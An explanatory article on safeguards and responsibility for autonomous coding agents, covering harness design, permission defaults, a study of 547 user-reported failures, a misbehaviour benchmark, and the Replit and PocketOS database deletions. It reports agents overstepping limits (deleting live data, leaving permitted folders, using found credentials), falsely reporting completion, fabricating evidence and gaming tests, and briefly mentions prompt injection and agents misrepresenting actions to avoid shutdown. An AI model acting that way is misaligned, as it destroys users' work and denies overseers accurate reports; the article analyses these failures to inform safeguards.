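# Autonomous AI agents with tool and code access: safeguards and responsibility

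## Agents that act without asking, and the parties behind them

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The software around the model carries out the actions it requests, so an agent can edit files, run programs, change a database or rent a server, while a chatbot can only answer. Two well-known examples are the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

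Claude Code used to rely on per-action approval, under which a person must accept each consequential step before it runs. This was still the default for every file write and typed command when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a different default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Users can still choose a setting that shows them every step.

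### One bug fix, step by step

The software around the model is called the harness, a term that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also uses. It gives the model its tools, applies the permission rules and carries out the actions the model requests, which are called tool calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which the harness executes. The harness then adds the output to the running text and sends it all back to the model. Because the model acts on files only through the harness, the harness is a natural place for a check.

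In an example from Anthropic's guide for developers, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It requests the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The example ends there, but in ordinary work two more steps follow. A commit records the change in the project's history on the developer's own machine. A push copies that history to a shared server, where colleagues, and often automatic release systems, pick it up.

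The table compares these six steps with Claude Code's Manual mode, which keeps per-action approval, and with the default that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes for version-controlled projects.

| Step | Claude Code, Manual mode | Codex, default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Asks | Runs |
| Read the code and its tests | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the file | Asks | Runs |
| Run the tests again | Asks, unless the user has pre-approved the test command | Runs |
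| Commit | Asks | Probably asks |
| Push | Asks | Asks, because a push needs the network |

A one-file repair therefore interrupts the user five times in Claude Code and about twice in Codex. Codex would probably ask before the commit because, by default, it makes the folder that holds the project's history read-only, and a commit has to write there. In Claude Code's newer default, all six steps would normally run without asking the user.

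Some permission prompts matter more than others. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user who carelessly approves a bad edit can undo it with a few keystrokes. It saves no such copy of a database or a live website. At a company that releases code automatically, carelessly approving a push could release broken code to customers.

### What an agent can reach

A shell is a text interface for typing commands to a computer, and an agent with a shell can do roughly anything the user could do by typing. A repository is the folder that holds a project's code and its change history. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. The system generally can't detect whether the holder is a person or an agent that found the credential in a file.

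A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, whatever the model decides. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, this lets users rely on enforced limits rather than on the agent's intentions alone. But Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, as Bolin notes, so tools that a user connects from other makers must enforce their own limits.

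Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs. An action's blast radius is everything it could damage if it went wrong. For example, an agent fixing a login bug needs write access to one repository. If its shell also holds a key to the live customer database, a stray command can destroy customer records unrelated to the task.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, ties an agent's risk directly to its privileges. One of its invented scenarios concerns a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of that access. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted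 agent carried out every action.

### What changes when nobody approves each step

When an agent needs approval for each action, somebody can refuse a mistaken action before it happens. Without approval, people may well learn of the mistake only from its effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log: an agent deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) on a shared server after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. It's unclear how many of these an approval prompt would have stopped, since users approve about 97% of Claude Code's prompts by Anthropic's count.

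An unattended agent also needs its permissions set before it starts work, because no one is there to decide each case as it comes up, such as an upload to an unfamiliar server. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a human.

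The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it may do, from its autonomy, how far it decides for itself when and how to do them. A deployer can set the two separately. For example, an agent that may only read a copy of some data can safely have a great deal of autonomy over how it reads. Once nobody is there to refuse a bad command, only the limits on the agent's access contain the damage, so the action-space has to provide much of the protection that refusals used to provide.

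People still review agents' work, but some of the review moves to the start of a task and the rest to the end. Claude Code's Plan Mode shows the user an intended course of action to edit and approve as a whole, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes as oversight of the strategy instead of the single step. At Adobe, engineers on one team receive finished pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes for colleagues to check. This works well for reviewing the code, but a pull request doesn't show whether the agent sent a token somewhere while writing it. Someone has to read the logs to find that out, and the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that agents' logs are long, repetitive and hard to get anything useful out of.

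### Small risks over many actions

An agent may rarely do harm on any one action and still be likely to do some eventually. Let p be the chance that a single action is harmful. The chance that it is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n actions in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance that any one action is harmful (p) is 1 in 10,000 and an agent takes 5,000 actions (n), the chance of no harmful action is (0.9999)^5,000, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one is about 39%. This value of p is an illustration, not a measurement of any product. The value of n is plausible, since Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message. At 250 calls per task, an agent would reach 5,000 actions in twenty tasks.

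The formula assumes that every action carries the same risk, that the actions are independent, and that nobody intervenes, none of which is quite true. Reading a file is far safer than deleting one, but if the average risk stays at 1 in 10,000, the expected number of harmful actions is still 0.5, and the chance of at least one can't exceed 50%. Dependence between actions matters more, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will tend to make several bad moves in the same session. For the same average risk, there are then fewer bad sessions, but each is worse. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, breaks the independence assumption more seriously, since the same planted text can reach many agents at once.

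Safer models reduce risk less than it seems if people respond by using them more. If p falls to 1 in 100,000, the figure for 5,000 actions drops to about 5%, but with ten times as many actions it returns to 39%. The formula also ignores the severity of harm, so an overwritten scratch file counts the same as a lost database. Limiting an agent's access reduces the severity of possible harm, which lowering p does not do.

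### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. An overeager action helps with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from the company's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much its action will affect, as when it deletes a shared resource that it mistook for a test copy. Prompt injection redirects the agent from the user's task to an attacker's. For example, an email might tell an inbox assistant to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance mentions agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown.

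In early 2026, Anthropic added that it did not see misalignment of this kind in practice. That statement now needs to be read with some care, because Anthropic has since published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Unauthorised access alone doesn't show which of the four causes was responsible.

The causes are hard to separate. Anthropic counts the deleted branches as overeager behaviour, but if the model took "old branches" to include the shared ones, "honest mistake" would fit about as well. The distinction makes no difference to blocking the action, and Anthropic's defence is the same for all four causes. It matters more for deciding who should have prevented the harm. Overeager behaviour points to the model's training, a mix-up between test and live systems points to whoever set them up and granted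 access, and an injection points at least partly to whoever let the agent read strangers' text while it had sensitive access.

### Who controls what

Five parties stand behind a typical agent:

- The model developer trains the model, and so influences how readily it stops to ask, how far it improvises and how it treats instructions from strangers.
- The tool maker builds the harness or product. It decides which tools come built in, what runs without a prompt and what the default settings are.
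- The deployer, or operator, puts the agent to work and gives it access. It chooses the tasks, the credentials, the sandbox and the rules.
- The user writes the request, answers whatever prompts remain and looks at the result. In a company this is usually an employee of the deployer.
- The cloud provider runs the servers and databases on which the agent acts. It decides how narrowly a customer can limit a credential, whether a deletion needs confirmation, and whether backups survive one.

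One party can fill several of these roles. Anthropic and OpenAI are each a model developer and a tool maker, and a freelance programmer is both deployer and user. Different companies can also supply the model and the tool in a single product. For example, a user can connect Codex's harness to another supplier's model if that supplier's service accepts the same kind of request.

Anthropic argues that safety depends on choices by every party, because a well-trained model can still fail through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. This argument is convenient for a model developer because it moves part of the burden onto customers, but the bug fix example supports it. Whether a bad push reaches the public depends on what the model proposed, whether the harness required approval, whether the deployer's release system accepts unreviewed code, and how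 clearly the user said what they wanted.

"Responsibility" can mean the duty to prevent harm by training, configuring, restricting or checking the agent, or it can mean liability, the obligation to compensate the victim or answer to a court or regulator afterwards. The two can fall on different parties. Suppose an agent finds a powerful database key in a repository and uses it to delete a table of customer records. The deployer could have kept the key out of the repository, the tool maker could have required a confirmation prompt, and the cloud provider could have delayed the deletion. Any of these measures might have prevented the loss, but a contract or a court could still make one of the three parties bear all of it.

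Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company can therefore ignore the framework without penalty and still be liable for damage its agents cause. In the framework, IMDA warns that involving many actors diffuses accountability, and asks organisations to settle who is responsible for what, both internally and with their suppliers. It also wants users to know what an agent can do, what data it can access and what their own responsibilities are.

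Working out afterwards what went wrong may be harder. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, several agents approve payments together, with one planning, one retrieving information and one executing, and a wrong payment goes out. Because each agent made only part of the decision and the logs are scattered, nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies recommend keeping a single audit log of everything that passes between agents and denying the agents permission to write to the logs.

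## What goes wrong: 547 failures reported by users of coding agents

Companies keep most agent logs private, so much of the public evidence about failures comes from complaints. Users of Claude Code and similar tools file bug reports, called issues, on GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, screened 16,586 issues and confirmed 547 cases in which an agent did harm, or nearly did. They excluded attacks such as prompt injection and studied only agents that had been asked to do something harmless.

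### How the researchers chose and labelled the failures

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 19 systems and dropped six whose issue pages consisted mostly of interface bugs and connection problems. Three language models then voted on each issue from the remaining 13 systems, which reduced the set to 789. The first author and two annotators read these and removed setup errors, feature requests framed as safety concerns, and ordinary bugs that had caused no harm, which left 547.

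For the labels, the first author drew up a provisional list of failure types from research papers and revised it while reading 118 issues. The two annotators practised on 100 issues and then labelled test sets of 30 and 39 on their own. The researchers compared the results with the first author's labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

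κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of cases on which the two agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The test sets scored very high, at 0.93 and 1.00. This suggests the annotators applied the scheme consistently, but it doesn't show that the complaints are accurate, since all the annotators were reading the same user's account.

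### The main failure modes

The finished catalogue has 33 types of failure. One issue can have several labels, so the counts add up to more than 547. The table lists seven of the most common types.

| Failure mode | Issues | Share of 547 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | 40.4% | Edited a configuration file after an order only to add code |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | Deleted 3,421 lines of working code |
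| Authorisation bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Left its permitted folder and edited another repository |
| Forgotten context | 89 | 16.3% | Trusted an eight-day-old notes file over the live code |
| False claim of completion | 86 | 15.7% | Reported undoing a change that was still there |
| Fabricated evidence | 53 | 9.7% | Invented a commit history to explain a crash |
| Leaked secrets | 44 | 8.0% | Put production keys into an outside service's logs |

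A constraint violation is a failure to follow an explicit instruction. In one complaint, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and wrote, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system no longer started. It also added a software library without checking that it would run on that service, which crashed the live system and forced an emergency return to an earlier version. When the developer objected to the configuration change, the agent falsely said it had undone it.

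Destructive operations are irreversible deletions that nobody authorised. The agent deleted the 3,421 lines mentioned in the table during an eight-hour session and wrote 555 lines of replacement code that didn't work. The user estimated the loss at 23 days of development. How much was permanently lost depends on what the user had committed beforehand, and complaints often omit such details.

In an authorisation bypass, the agent gets around an access rule, a list of forbidden commands or the edge of its sandbox. In the table's example, it typed a file path that led upwards out of its own folder. The harness should enforce folder boundaries, so if an agent can leave by typing a different path, the tool maker probably shares responsibility. Breaking an instruction, by contrast, is mainly the model's failure, because an instruction is only text that the model reads.

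The forgotten-context example was a near miss. The agent read an old project file, concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild it. This type of failure seems to have become rarer. Al Hasan and Biswas count 22 cases in September 2025, then fewer every month, down to 5 in January 2026. They suggest that newer models' ability to handle longer texts may explain the drop, but they can't confirm this because the issues don't consistently record which model was running.

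The leak began during routine debugging, when a web address kept returning an authorisation error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, found some in a settings file and sent them with its next request. The token search in Anthropic's internal log began in much the same way.

Some of the rarer failures go unnoticed at first. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte test dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

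Researchers had written little about most of these failures. Al Hasan and Biswas also searched 22 leading conferences and journals and found 185 relevant papers, of which two dealt with constraint violations and none with destructive operations. Ten dealt with copyright violations and six with invented software packages, though each of those problems appeared in just one of the 547 issues. Much of the earlier work concerned models that suggested code for a person to accept and couldn't delete anything themselves. More recently, *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) listed destructive changes, leaked secrets and unsupported claims of success among the main risks for OpenAI's Codex. That is some reason to think these kinds of failure aren't peculiar to Claude Code, although the list is based on how Codex works, not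 on incidents.

### False reports without an intent to deceive

Al Hasan and Biswas classify false claims of completion as "deception", which they define as an agent's unsupported statement that it has taken an action or looked into a problem. They use "fabrication" when the agent also forges evidence, such as a test log. A further 50 issues fall under "false assurance", where the agent presents flawed work with great confidence. One agent described code as ready for production when it contained 16 serious security holes. The researchers say they use these terms to describe patterns in the output and make no claim about what the model intended.

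An agent can make a false report without intending to deceive. The model generates the message that ends the agent's loop the same way it generates any other text, and the basic loop has no step that checks this message against the state of the files. After a long series of edits, a message announcing success is a likely continuation whether or not the edits worked.

Confessions should also be treated with caution. A model will readily admit guilt when an angry user demands an explanation, so the admission is weak evidence of what caused the earlier behaviour. After the crash for which it had invented a commit history, the agent wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." Al Hasan and Biswas quote this as something the agent revealed.

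Users often check the agent's own account first, which is a problem when that account is wrong. In the web-service case, the agent even reported that a comparison of the files showed no changes. The developer could have run that comparison in a few seconds. Al Hasan and Biswas want tools to do such checks automatically, by tying every claim of success to the harness's record of commands and file changes.

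### How severe the failures were, and during what work

The researchers rated each failure from 1, a trivial matter of style, to 5, immediate and irreversible harm. They placed 176 failures at level 4 and 150 at level 5, so 326 of the 547 (about 60%) count as high or critical. Users described degraded systems in 411 issues, lost data in 170, security breaches in 101 and financial losses in 48.

The top level, critical harm, is broader than its name suggests. One of the paper's two examples is the $2,400 cloud bill, which is a painful sum for a lone developer but much less serious than losing a company's customer records.

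Bug fixing and setup or configuration work together account for over 65% of the failures. Both require the agent to change things, and most of their failures were of high or critical severity (65.1% in bug fixing and 68.4% in setup). Less than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation were that serious. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that risk grows with an agent's power to change its environment.

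That is plausible, but the 65% figure can't establish it, because developers may use agents mostly to fix bugs. The severity comparison is somewhat better evidence, since it uses only the failures within each kind of task, but it still depends on which failures people reported.

### Why a blocked agent changes its environment instead of stopping

Suppose an agent has to make a failing test pass and can't find the bug. A careful contractor would stop and ask. In the 547 issues, agents typically changed something else. Al Hasan and Biswas count 155 unauthorised modifications during bug fixing and another 155 during setup. (These numbers come from a second set of labels, for what the agent actually did, so they don't match the failure modes in the table.)

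The agent's loop is part of the explanation. When a command fails, the model receives the error message like any other result and chooses its next action, so each error looks like the next problem to solve. If the error comes from a missing password, searching the disk for one and disabling the check that requires it both count as solutions.

Al Hasan and Biswas also attribute 122 failures to what they call reward exploitation, in which an agent satisfies a stand-in for the goal, such as a passing test, without achieving the goal. One agent got rid of type errors by turning the faulty validation code into comments, which the computer ignores, so the validation no longer ran.

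The user's prohibition may be many steps back in the text. The most common contributing factor, in 244 issues, is that the agent prioritized its immediate task over an instruction limiting how to do it. The agent also needs enough access to break the instruction. An agent that can only read files, for example, can't weaken a test to make it pass.

This account fits the cases well, but it is an interpretation, because public complaints rarely include a full record of the agent's steps. The researchers examined 15 cases more closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate that split reliably, but they suggest that better models alone won't prevent all of these failures.

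The paper's conclusion that autonomous agents "rarely fail safely" is also too strong, because a collection of harmful failures can't show how often agents stop harmlessly. Users have little reason to complain when an agent gets stuck, stops and asks for help, and the screening would have discarded such a complaint anyway.

### Replit, July 2025

In one well-known case, an agent broke an instruction, deleted data and made a false report. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with the agent of Replit, whose product lets people make software by describing what they want. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the agent had deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

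The freeze was only a written instruction. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters and adds that Replit's system offered no way to enforce a freeze. The preview and live versions of the app also shared a database, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised. An agent doing experimental work therefore had full access to the live data. When some of its queries came back empty, it ran the destructive commands.

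The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) wouldn't work, but he was able to recover the data anyway. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. If so, the agent made a confident guess because it lacked information, which explains the false statement without assuming that it wanted to conceal anything.

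Missing documentation wouldn't explain everything Lemkin described. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database (2025), he also claimed that the agent had invented 4,000 users, fabricated reports and misstated test results. These claims rest on his account, and the agent's own statements do little to confirm them. Its message to Lemkin that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" looks exaggerated, because by SaaStr's account he had been building the app for nine days.

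The false report could have harmed Lemkin more than the deletion did, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that was still recoverable. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim rather than rely on it.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, gave the agent access to its documentation and started work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit also planned to compensate Lemkin, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Only separating the databases would have kept the agent away from the live data. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's changes did not protect users of other products. In April 2026, a different company's agent deleted the live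 database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds.

### Complaints have no denominator

About 3% of the complaints (547 of 16,586) met the researchers' criteria. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of tasks that agents attempted, which GitHub doesn't record. Without that number, the rise in failure labels from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July could mean that agents got worse or just that more people used them.

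The sample also leans towards failures that are easy to notice. Users are more likely to report a lost database than a reworded comment in an unrelated file, which they may never see. Expensive failures can be missed too, as the cloud bill nearly was. Incidents that companies handle internally don't appear on GitHub. Claude Code dominates the sample, and every individual complaint that Al Hasan and Biswas cite comes from its issue page. They attribute this dominance to its popularity and its users' activity on GitHub, so the numbers can't be used to compare it with rival products.

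Complaints can show how agents fail when they have real access and somebody has something to lose. They also show how failures combine. A laboratory would be unlikely to test an agent with eleven warnings in capitals, a shared database and missing documentation together.

### A benchmark with rates

To measure how often agents fail, researchers have to set the tasks themselves. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,427 short tasks built from 115 real code repositories. Each task asks the agent to complete a function (a small named piece of a program), delete a file, move code between files, or run or test an existing function. Each run uses its own copy of the code. Afterwards the researchers check for eleven kinds of misbehaviour, including changes that the task didn't call for.

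The researchers tested three openly available agents (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno), each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. They also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of the ten combinations attempted 1,000 tasks. All the models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. The table shows how often five of the combinations edited unrelated files or made unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages or altering the project's history.

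| Agent and model | Unrelated files edited: writing code | Unrelated files edited: managing files | Unrelated files edited: running or testing | Environment changed: writing code | Environment changed: managing files | Environment changed: running or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% | 28.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 10.0% | 16.5% |
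| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 12.5% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 15.5% | 53.0% |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% |

In these five combinations, the rates are highest for running and testing, where the agent has no reason to edit the project's existing files. This supports the account of blocked agents, because old code often won't run at first and the agent then repairs whatever is stopping it. When asked to test one function, smolagents with Gemini edited two unrelated source files to get around a compatibility problem and reported a successful test. In another run, it overwrote a source file with dummy content so that a function would run, deleted the file while cleaning up, and again reported success.

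The harness matters as well as the model. Gemini changed the environment in 53% of running and testing tasks under OpenHands and in 11% under smolagents. Do and colleagues trace many of OpenHands's unrelated edits to a file tool that combines reading and writing, so the agent can write even when its task only requires reading. They gave smolagents no separate tool for typing shell commands, which probably explains part of the gap.

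Claude Code failed to do what the task asked in 0.5% of running and testing tasks, but it changed the environment in 28% of them. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a benchmark that measured only the result.

In the deletion tasks, neither smolagents nor OpenHands deleted anything else when the prompt named the file to delete. When the agent had to work out which file in a folder didn't belong there, it deleted a legitimate file in 26% to 92% of runs, depending on the combination. These figures are rough because there were only 50 such tasks per combination, but the danger clearly lies in letting the agent decide which files are superfluous.

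### How far to trust the rates

Some of the benchmark's most striking results involve mild offences. OpenHands with GPT-5 made unwanted changes inside the function in 59% of code-writing tasks. For these tasks, the benchmark counts only changes to the function's built-in description, so the agent had reworded a few lines of explanation.

The figures for environment changes have a more serious weakness. A program detects unrelated edits by comparing files, but a language model judges from the log whether the agent changed the environment unnecessarily. Do and colleagues checked this judge against human annotators on 200 runs and found 92.5% agreement, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.01. If both figures cover the same 200 runs, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 15. Since most runs were clean, kappa could then be negative only if the two never flagged the same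 run.

The researchers reply that kappa falls sharply when violations are rare, even if raw agreement is high. That's true, but the judge's job is to find those rare violations, so the environment columns are much less reliable than the columns for unrelated edits.

People could also disagree about what counts as unnecessary. The prompts are about a sentence long and don't forbid installing packages, so a developer who asks an agent to run a function might be glad that it installed a missing library first. Because nobody depends on the copied code, the benchmark can measure how often an agent oversteps but not how much damage that would do at a company. It also doesn't test long sessions that start with an explicit prohibition, which is the situation behind many of the GitHub complaints.

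In a small test of whether written warnings work, Do and colleagues gave agents running Gemini a list of twelve rules, including "Limit all changes strictly to what the task requires". The average rate across all eleven measures went from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. When they combined a selection of the rules with narrow tools, including one that can only rewrite a single function, the averages fell to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands. The improvement was smaller in OpenHands, where the agent could still use the ordinary file editor and the shell.

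## PocketOS, April 2026: a production database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS had written rules for its agent too. The company makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, gave its version the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

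### From a credential mismatch to a deleted database

The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. By Crane's account, nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers.

To do that, the agent needed an access token, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses for its services. The agent then ran a single shell command using curl, a standard program for sending web requests. The command sent the token, the instruction "volumeDelete" and the volume's ID to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to the service.

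The token was valid, so the API deleted the volume immediately. The volume held PocketOS's live data, and Railway's backups of it disappeared from the dashboard at the same time. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

It still isn't clear how a job in staging reached live data. Abdelwahab writes only that the agent deleted a production volume, so it may have picked the wrong one. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the storage the agent deleted to fix the staging problem was tied to the live database. If staging and production shared a volume, PocketOS had much the same weakness as Lemkin's app at Replit.

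### More than thirty hours without the data

On Saturday, the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored it, so customers could use the software again, but without any bookings or sign-ups made after the backup. People were arriving at rental offices to collect cars, and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

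When Crane published his post, more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it. In the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed that timing.

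The recovery was therefore quick once the right person was involved, and most of the outage was spent waiting. It's hard to tell why the wait was so long. Crane says in his first post that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and that Cooper replied, "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Later in the same post, Crane complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly.

Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made PocketOS's own backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that they still existed in some form. Neither he nor Cooper says which copy Railway used. Either way, many headlines were wrong to claim that the agent had destroyed all the backups, though Crane had good reason to believe this when he wrote his post.

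### Where the accounts conflict

Crane and Railway agree that the agent found a token on PocketOS's side and used it to call the API, which immediately deleted a production volume. They disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, which cover a single workspace or a single project and can be tied to one environment. PocketOS's token had the widest scope, the whole account. "The right scope existed," Abdelwahab writes, though he concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced an overly powerful token.

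Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but it's less clear that any of them suited this job. Apart from a system for outside apps that act on a user's behalf, the options he lists limit where a token works, not which operations it can perform. PocketOS wanted to manage web addresses, presumably for its live services. A token limited to the production environment would have allowed that, but by his description it might still have been able to delete the production volume. Limiting tokens by environment would have protected the live data only if the agent had needed a staging token and found one.

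Cursor and Anthropic have said very little publicly about the incident. ABC News asked both for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither outlet had received a reply when it published. Crane is therefore the main source for what the agent did before it called the API and what instructions it had. He also writes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" in Cursor's Plan Mode after an agent kept running commands even though the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

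### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The reply begins with an order in capitals never to guess, followed by "and that's exactly what I did". According to the reply, the agent also hadn't verified anything, hadn't read Railway's documentation and had run a destructive command that nobody requested. Crane calls this "the agent on the record, in writing". PC Gamer wrote in a headline, collected by the AI Incident Database, that the AI "cheerfully admits" what it did.

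The reply, like the confessions in the GitHub complaints, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model would probably have produced an apologetic answer whatever caused the deletion. Live Science also cites earlier findings that agents can be sycophantic. Crane published neither his exact question nor the session log, so outsiders can't tell how much his wording shaped the answer. Futurism made a similar point about his whole account, which relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself.

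The agent seems to have confessed to too much. Its reply treats the deletion as a plain violation of a system rule against destructive git commands, such as forced pushes, unless the user asks for them. (Git is the program that keeps a project's change history.) The agent deleted the database through a web request to a cloud provider, which isn't a git command, so the rule as quoted didn't literally cover it, though a careful reader would still have understood the rule's purpose.

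Some of the reply could be checked against a session log, which would show whether the agent opened the documentation, whether it looked up the volume before deleting it, and whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The statement that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging is harder to check because it describes a belief. Any reasoning the model wrote just before the command would be better evidence of that belief than the later reply, but not conclusive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, acknowledges that the company's tools for studying whether such reasoning is faithful "remain limited".

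The choice of remedy depends partly on the cause. If the agent really did guess, a stronger instruction to verify may not help much, because PocketOS seems to have had such a rule already. If it confused two identification numbers, clearer labels might help more. A token that can't delete anything would prevent the deletion in either case.

### Seven barriers and who controlled them

The table lists the barriers that could have prevented the loss or reduced it.

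| Barrier | Who controlled it | State on 24 April | Would it have stopped the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow token | Railway designed the options; PocketOS chose | Token covered the whole account | Yes, if it couldn't delete volumes or couldn't reach production |
| Token stored out of reach | PocketOS | In an unrelated file that the agent could read | Yes, unless the agent found another key |
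| Staging separate from production | PocketOS, with Railway's tools | Token worked in both; the volume may have been shared | Yes, if both data and access were separate |
| Approval of the command | Cursor built the control; PocketOS used it | Not publicly known | Yes, if the person understood the command |
| Confirmation or delay of deletion | Railway | 48-hour delay in the dashboard, none in the API | Yes, with a delay |
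| Backups held elsewhere | Railway and PocketOS | Railway had off-site copies; Crane could reach only an old one | No, but they made recovery possible |
| The model's restraint | Anthropic through training; Cursor and PocketOS through instructions | The agent used a token it had found and deleted without asking | Yes |

Confirmation was the most disputed barrier. Crane complained that the API didn't require anyone to type "DELETE". In a Hacker News thread copied on Brian Lovin's site, a commenter objected that an API has nowhere to type it, so the confirmation step belongs in the program that sends the request. That's a reasonable objection to typed confirmation, which an agent could supply by itself anyway, but it doesn't apply to Crane's other suggestion, approval by text message or email. Railway chose a simpler remedy and extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to the API. The delay works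 regardless of what the agent types, as long as somebody notices within two days.

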